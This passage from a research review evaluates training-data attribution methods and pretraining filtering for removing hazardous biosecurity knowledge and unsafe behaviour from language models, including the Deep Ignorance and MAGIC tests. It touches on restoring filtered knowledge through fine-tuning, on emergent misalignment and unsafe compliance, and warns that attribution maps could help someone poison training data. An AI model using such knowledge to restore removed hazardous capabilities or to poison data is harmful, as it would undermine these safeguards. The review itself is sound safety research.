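Planted-fact tests mostly measure whether a method can find one source. On the altered facts that Jiao and colleagues used, the gradient cosine had a nearly perfect mean reciprocal rank (MRR) with Llama-3.1-8B, but its top 50 results included only 63% of the correct examples, although they could have included about 81%.

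There is some evidence that deleting training examples can remove a fact from a model. In a test by Yu and colleagues, deleting the examples that EK-FAC selected roughly halved accuracy on real facts, but the model had learned those facts in fine-tuning.

Near-complete recall is the hardest evidence to get. Suppose that a method finds each document stating a fact 90% of the time, independently of the others:

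| Documents stating the fact | Chance of finding them all | Average number missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.1 |
| 10 | 35% | 1 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 5 |

No gradient method in the studies of natural facts came close to 90%. Several did on invented functions, but Yu and colleagues knew how many documents to look for in those tests. A developer wouldn't know where in the ranking to stop. Even perfect recall might not be enough, since the Wikipedia model in Sindlinger and colleagues' deletion experiment still retained most of its facts.

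### How developers filter hazardous text now

A simpler alternative to attribution is to sort documents by topic before training. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (2023) proposed an early version, in which security experts would list the most dangerous publications and developers would leave them out of the training data.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed public test. The researchers had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on subjects related to biological threats, and flagged any pretraining document with at least two of these terms. Their strong filter deleted all the flagged documents, which made up 8.42% of the total. A weaker version had a classifier read the flagged documents in the last phase of training and put back those it judged harmless, which used less than 1% of the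 training compute.

They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the filtered data. They tested the models with *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which asks about precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge because a public test of the hazardous knowledge itself would help attackers. The models trained on filtered data scored no better than chance when they had to judge each answer on its own instead of choosing from a list. Their general knowledge showed no visible damage.

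This is good evidence that filtering can remove knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues also tried to bring the knowledge back by fine-tuning the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of related text. The models resisted this more than ten times as long as models that had received safeguards only after pretraining. This is among the strongest evidence so far that little relevant knowledge remained, since a little fine-tuning often restores knowledge that training has only suppressed. The filtered models could still use hazardous information in the prompt.

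Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered single tokens instead of whole documents. They used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. After token filtering, the largest model did no better on medical text than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. Document filtering was much less effective, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the compute.

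Developers of biological models can often filter training data by source without using attribution, because database entries name the organism. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the training data for Evo 2, a genome model, leaves out viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals and plants), and the training data for ESM3-open, a protein model, leaves out a large set of viral proteins.

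Companies that train the largest language models also filter their training data, but in 2025 O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the developers who mentioned filtering gave precise details of what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked the result. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many relevant documents those filters miss, so they can't judge whether attribution could add anything.

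### What supporters of attribution expect

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, argues that attribution could reveal which examples shape malicious behaviour, so developers could filter them out before training the next generation of models.

Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, an open-source attribution library, are more specific about the method. For ambitious filtering of text such as biosecurity knowledge, where accuracy has to be very high, they suggest that unrolled differentiation may be the most suitable choice. Influence functions look at one saved copy of the model, but unrolled differentiation follows the whole training run. Its exact version, MAGIC, works in three steps:

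1. It trains the model and saves enough intermediate states to reconstruct every update.
2. It measures the loss on the query with the final model.
3. It works backwards through the updates to calculate how a little more weight on each training example would have changed that loss.

MAGIC's gain in accuracy is large. Quirke and colleagues tested each method on a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, comparing its predictions with the results of 400 retraining runs. The rank correlation was 0.983 for MAGIC, 0.257 for EK-FAC and 0.184 for TrackStar. None of the studies that compared planted and natural facts used MAGIC, so the size of its accuracy gap between the two is unknown.

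MAGIC needs the intermediate states of training, which most developers don't publish. Outsiders can therefore use it only on their own fine-tuning runs, not to trace what a model learned in pretraining.

### One test on biosecurity text

Quirke and colleagues also ran what seems to be the closest published test of attribution on hazardous technical knowledge. They took a strongly filtered *Deep Ignorance* model, which had learned little of the subject in pretraining, and fine-tuned it on 130 million tokens, 85% of them from documents on biothreat-related subjects. They used MAGIC to score each token by its effect on the model's answers to WMDP questions.

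Retraining the model without the highest-scoring 10% of tokens raised the loss on the questions by 0.062. Removing a random 10% instead raised it by 0.003.

The comparison with random tokens, which the removal tests on facts lacked, shows that MAGIC can pick out tokens that matter more than most. But the effect is small in absolute terms. A rise of 0.062 multiplies the typical probability of the right answer by $e^{-0.062}$, or 0.94, which would take it from 50% to 47%, far from removing the ability. The removal couldn't have done much more, because at least 97 million tokens from the hazardous collection stayed in the training data.

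The set-up also makes the search easy, because about six in seven tokens came from the hazardous collection. The same material would be a small part of a pretraining corpus. The researchers chose the fine-tuning text themselves, so the test resembles the planted-fact half of a benchmark and has no counterpart for naturally learned facts. They don't report how many of the relevant documents MAGIC found.

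### Unsafe conversations hidden among harmless ones

The best comparison of attribution with classifiers comes from a different task in the benchmark by Jiao and colleagues. They hid 66 to 97 unsafe conversations among 10,000 harmless ones, fine-tuned a model on the mixture, and tested how well each method ranked the unsafe conversations above the harmless ones. Each method scored every training example against a separate set of 10 to 30 unsafe examples. They ran the test separately with unsafe conversations from ToxicChat, XSTest-response and JailbreakBench.

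The task tests unsafe dialogue, such as a user asking for help with a disinformation campaign and the model complying, not technical knowledge. A classifier can recognise a harmful request partly from its wording and intent, which might be harder to do with a scientific paper.

The measure is AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. It is roughly the share of the ranked list that is unsafe down to each unsafe example, averaged over all the unsafe examples. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.01 here. Unlike MRR, AUPRC is lower for every unsafe example that a method ranks low, so it better measures how completely the method finds them.

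In a second version of the test, the researchers added 66 to 121 safe conversations in a similar style, such as ones where the model refuses a harmful request. The table shows the average over the three collections. Llama Guard and WildGuard are language models trained to classify unsafe content.

| Method | Harmless conversations only | With similar safe conversations |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.827 | 0.817 |
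| Llama Guard | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| LESS, Pythia-1B | 0.704 | 0.515 |
| Representation similarity, Pythia-1B | 0.672 | 0.498 |
| EK-FAC, Pythia-1B | 0.571 | 0.313 |
| Representation similarity, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.627 | 0.372 |

The safe look-alikes lowered LESS's score on Pythia by 0.19 and hardly affected the two classifiers. Jiao and colleagues conclude that attribution methods react to style even when the intent differs. OpenAI's moderation tool, also a classifier, scored only 0.253 with the look-alikes, about half as much as LESS on Pythia.

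About nine tenths of LESS's drop on Pythia comes from JailbreakBench, where its score fell from a perfect 1.000 to 0.484. On XSTest-response its score stayed about the same, at 0.724 and 0.734. Jiao and colleagues think the attribution methods did well on JailbreakBench at first because its conversations are so uniform. This looks like the pattern with planted facts, where a set with a distinctive form can make a method look more accurate than it is until similar examples appear alongside it.

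A developer investigating a dangerous answer would start from the model's own words, and attribution was much less accurate with such text as the query. With unsafe answers written by Pythia as the queries, LESS's AUPRC on the three collections was 0.097, 0.006 and 0.002, even without the look-alikes. The last two are no better than a random ranking. One likely reason is that most words in a long answer are harmless. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2025) found that these outweigh the few words that carry the unsafe content.

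A method from Quirke and colleagues may avoid this problem. The model writes several answers to a prompt, another model scores how strongly each shows the unwanted behaviour, and attribution traces the difference back to the training data. They tested it on emergent misalignment, in which a model misbehaves broadly after narrow fine-tuning, and report that filtering the data this way reduced the misbehaviour about as much as filtering with WildGuard did, and sometimes more.

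### Deleting what attribution finds

Jiao and colleagues also deleted the 30 examples that each method ranked highest and retrained the models. GPT-4o then judged how often the models fully complied with unsafe requests. Averaging their nine results for each method (three models on three collections) gives:

| Deleted before retraining | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 49.6% |
| WildGuard's top 30 | 48.9% |
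| Representation similarity's top 30 | 47.1% |
| LESS's top 30 | 40.7% |
| Every unsafe example | 40.1% |

WildGuard was better than LESS at recognising unsafe conversations, but deleting the ones it selected made almost no difference. Deleting the examples LESS selected lowered the rate in eight of the nine cases. On average, this worked about as well as deleting every unsafe example, although it removed at most 30 of them. As in the removal tests on facts, the examples that best fit a description were not the ones that influenced the model most.

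The result is weaker than it looks. The percentages are consistent with tests of only 30, 10 and 30 prompts, which are also the sizes of the example sets LESS used to choose what to delete. If these were the same prompts, LESS had an advantage over WildGuard, which had no access to them. The researchers also ran this test only without the safe look-alikes, the setting in which LESS ranks best.

The last row matters more for hazardous knowledge. With every planted example removed, the models still gave unsafe answers 40% of the time, so about four fifths of the behaviour had another source, most likely pretraining. Even a perfect attribution method would have missed that source if it searched only the fine-tuning data.

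Deleting documents looks less promising in results from pretraining itself. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Coalson and colleagues on a 160-million-parameter model. Deleting the 10% of documents that EK-FAC ranked as most responsible for toxic output reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Deleting half of the documents reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at language in general.

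Working with tokens did much better. Coalson and colleagues adjusted the attribution scores to account for words that also matter to harmless output, then penalised the model during training for learning the worst 2% of tokens. Toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10, so attribution had found the right material, but whole documents were too coarse a unit. However, toxicity is a general tendency, and methods that reduce it may not work on specific facts.

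### Is hazardous knowledge harder to trace than other knowledge?

No published study appears to have measured the gap on hazardous facts. It could plausibly be larger or smaller than the gap on ordinary facts, depending on how hazardous knowledge is spread through the training data.

Much hazardous knowledge probably has the properties that lower attribution scores. A model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, so a search has to cover the whole corpus. General principles are redundant because they appear in many textbooks and articles. Scientific papers are long, and only a few sentences in each may matter. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) points out that hazardous and harmless science share vocabulary, concepts and explanations, so there are also many look-alikes. The paper proposes keeping hazardous sentences in the data and placing a special marker before each, but someone still has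 to find them.

The same overlap is a problem for word lists and classifiers. O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter avoided the problem by deleting everything that might be relevant, including a lot of harmless biology.

O'Brien and colleagues, however, speculate that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small subset of documents, which would explain why filtering removed biological knowledge so well when it works poorly against toxicity. If they are right, hazardous details would be less redundant than common facts, which should help a method like TRAK. But rare facts aren't necessarily easy to trace, as TrackStar's results on C4 showed.

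A model could assemble a dangerous answer from pieces that are each harmless, and then no document would contain the answer for a text search to find. An influence method could in principle still find the pieces, so a low MRR on natural facts isn't proof that it would fail in such cases.

### Using attribution to check a filter

The most realistic use of attribution may be to look for text that a classifier missed. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier finds text that *contains* medical knowledge, which is only a proxy for text that *teaches* it. They give the example of GPT-2, which learned some French from short passages, such as quoted sentences, inside the English documents it was trained on. A filter that judged each document as a whole would have let most of those documents through.

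A developer could take the hazardous questions that a filtered model still answers correctly, trace each answer, and read the top-ranked documents that the filter had let through. Any hazardous document among them could become a training example for the next version of the filter's classifier. This requires finding only one such document per question, so a method with poor recall could still be useful. Finding no more hazardous documents wouldn't show that the filter had missed nothing else, because attribution might have failed to find them.

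The check takes a lot of compute. In a separate test on choosing pretraining data, Jiao and colleagues estimated that scoring a million documents with the gradient cosine took ten times as much compute as training on the 100,000 it selected, so scoring a document takes about as much as training on it. The classifier in the same test used under 1% as much. A classifier can also work before training starts, while attribution needs a model that has already learned the material, so only a later model can benefit.

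Attribution results are also sensitive. Matlin and colleagues warn that a map from abilities to their sources could help someone poison a model's training data or concentrate harmful skills in a new model. A list of the documents that contribute most to a hazardous ability would be useful to an attacker, and a better attribution method would make it more useful. O'Brien and colleagues decided not to release the documents their filters removed, even though those were sorted only by topic.
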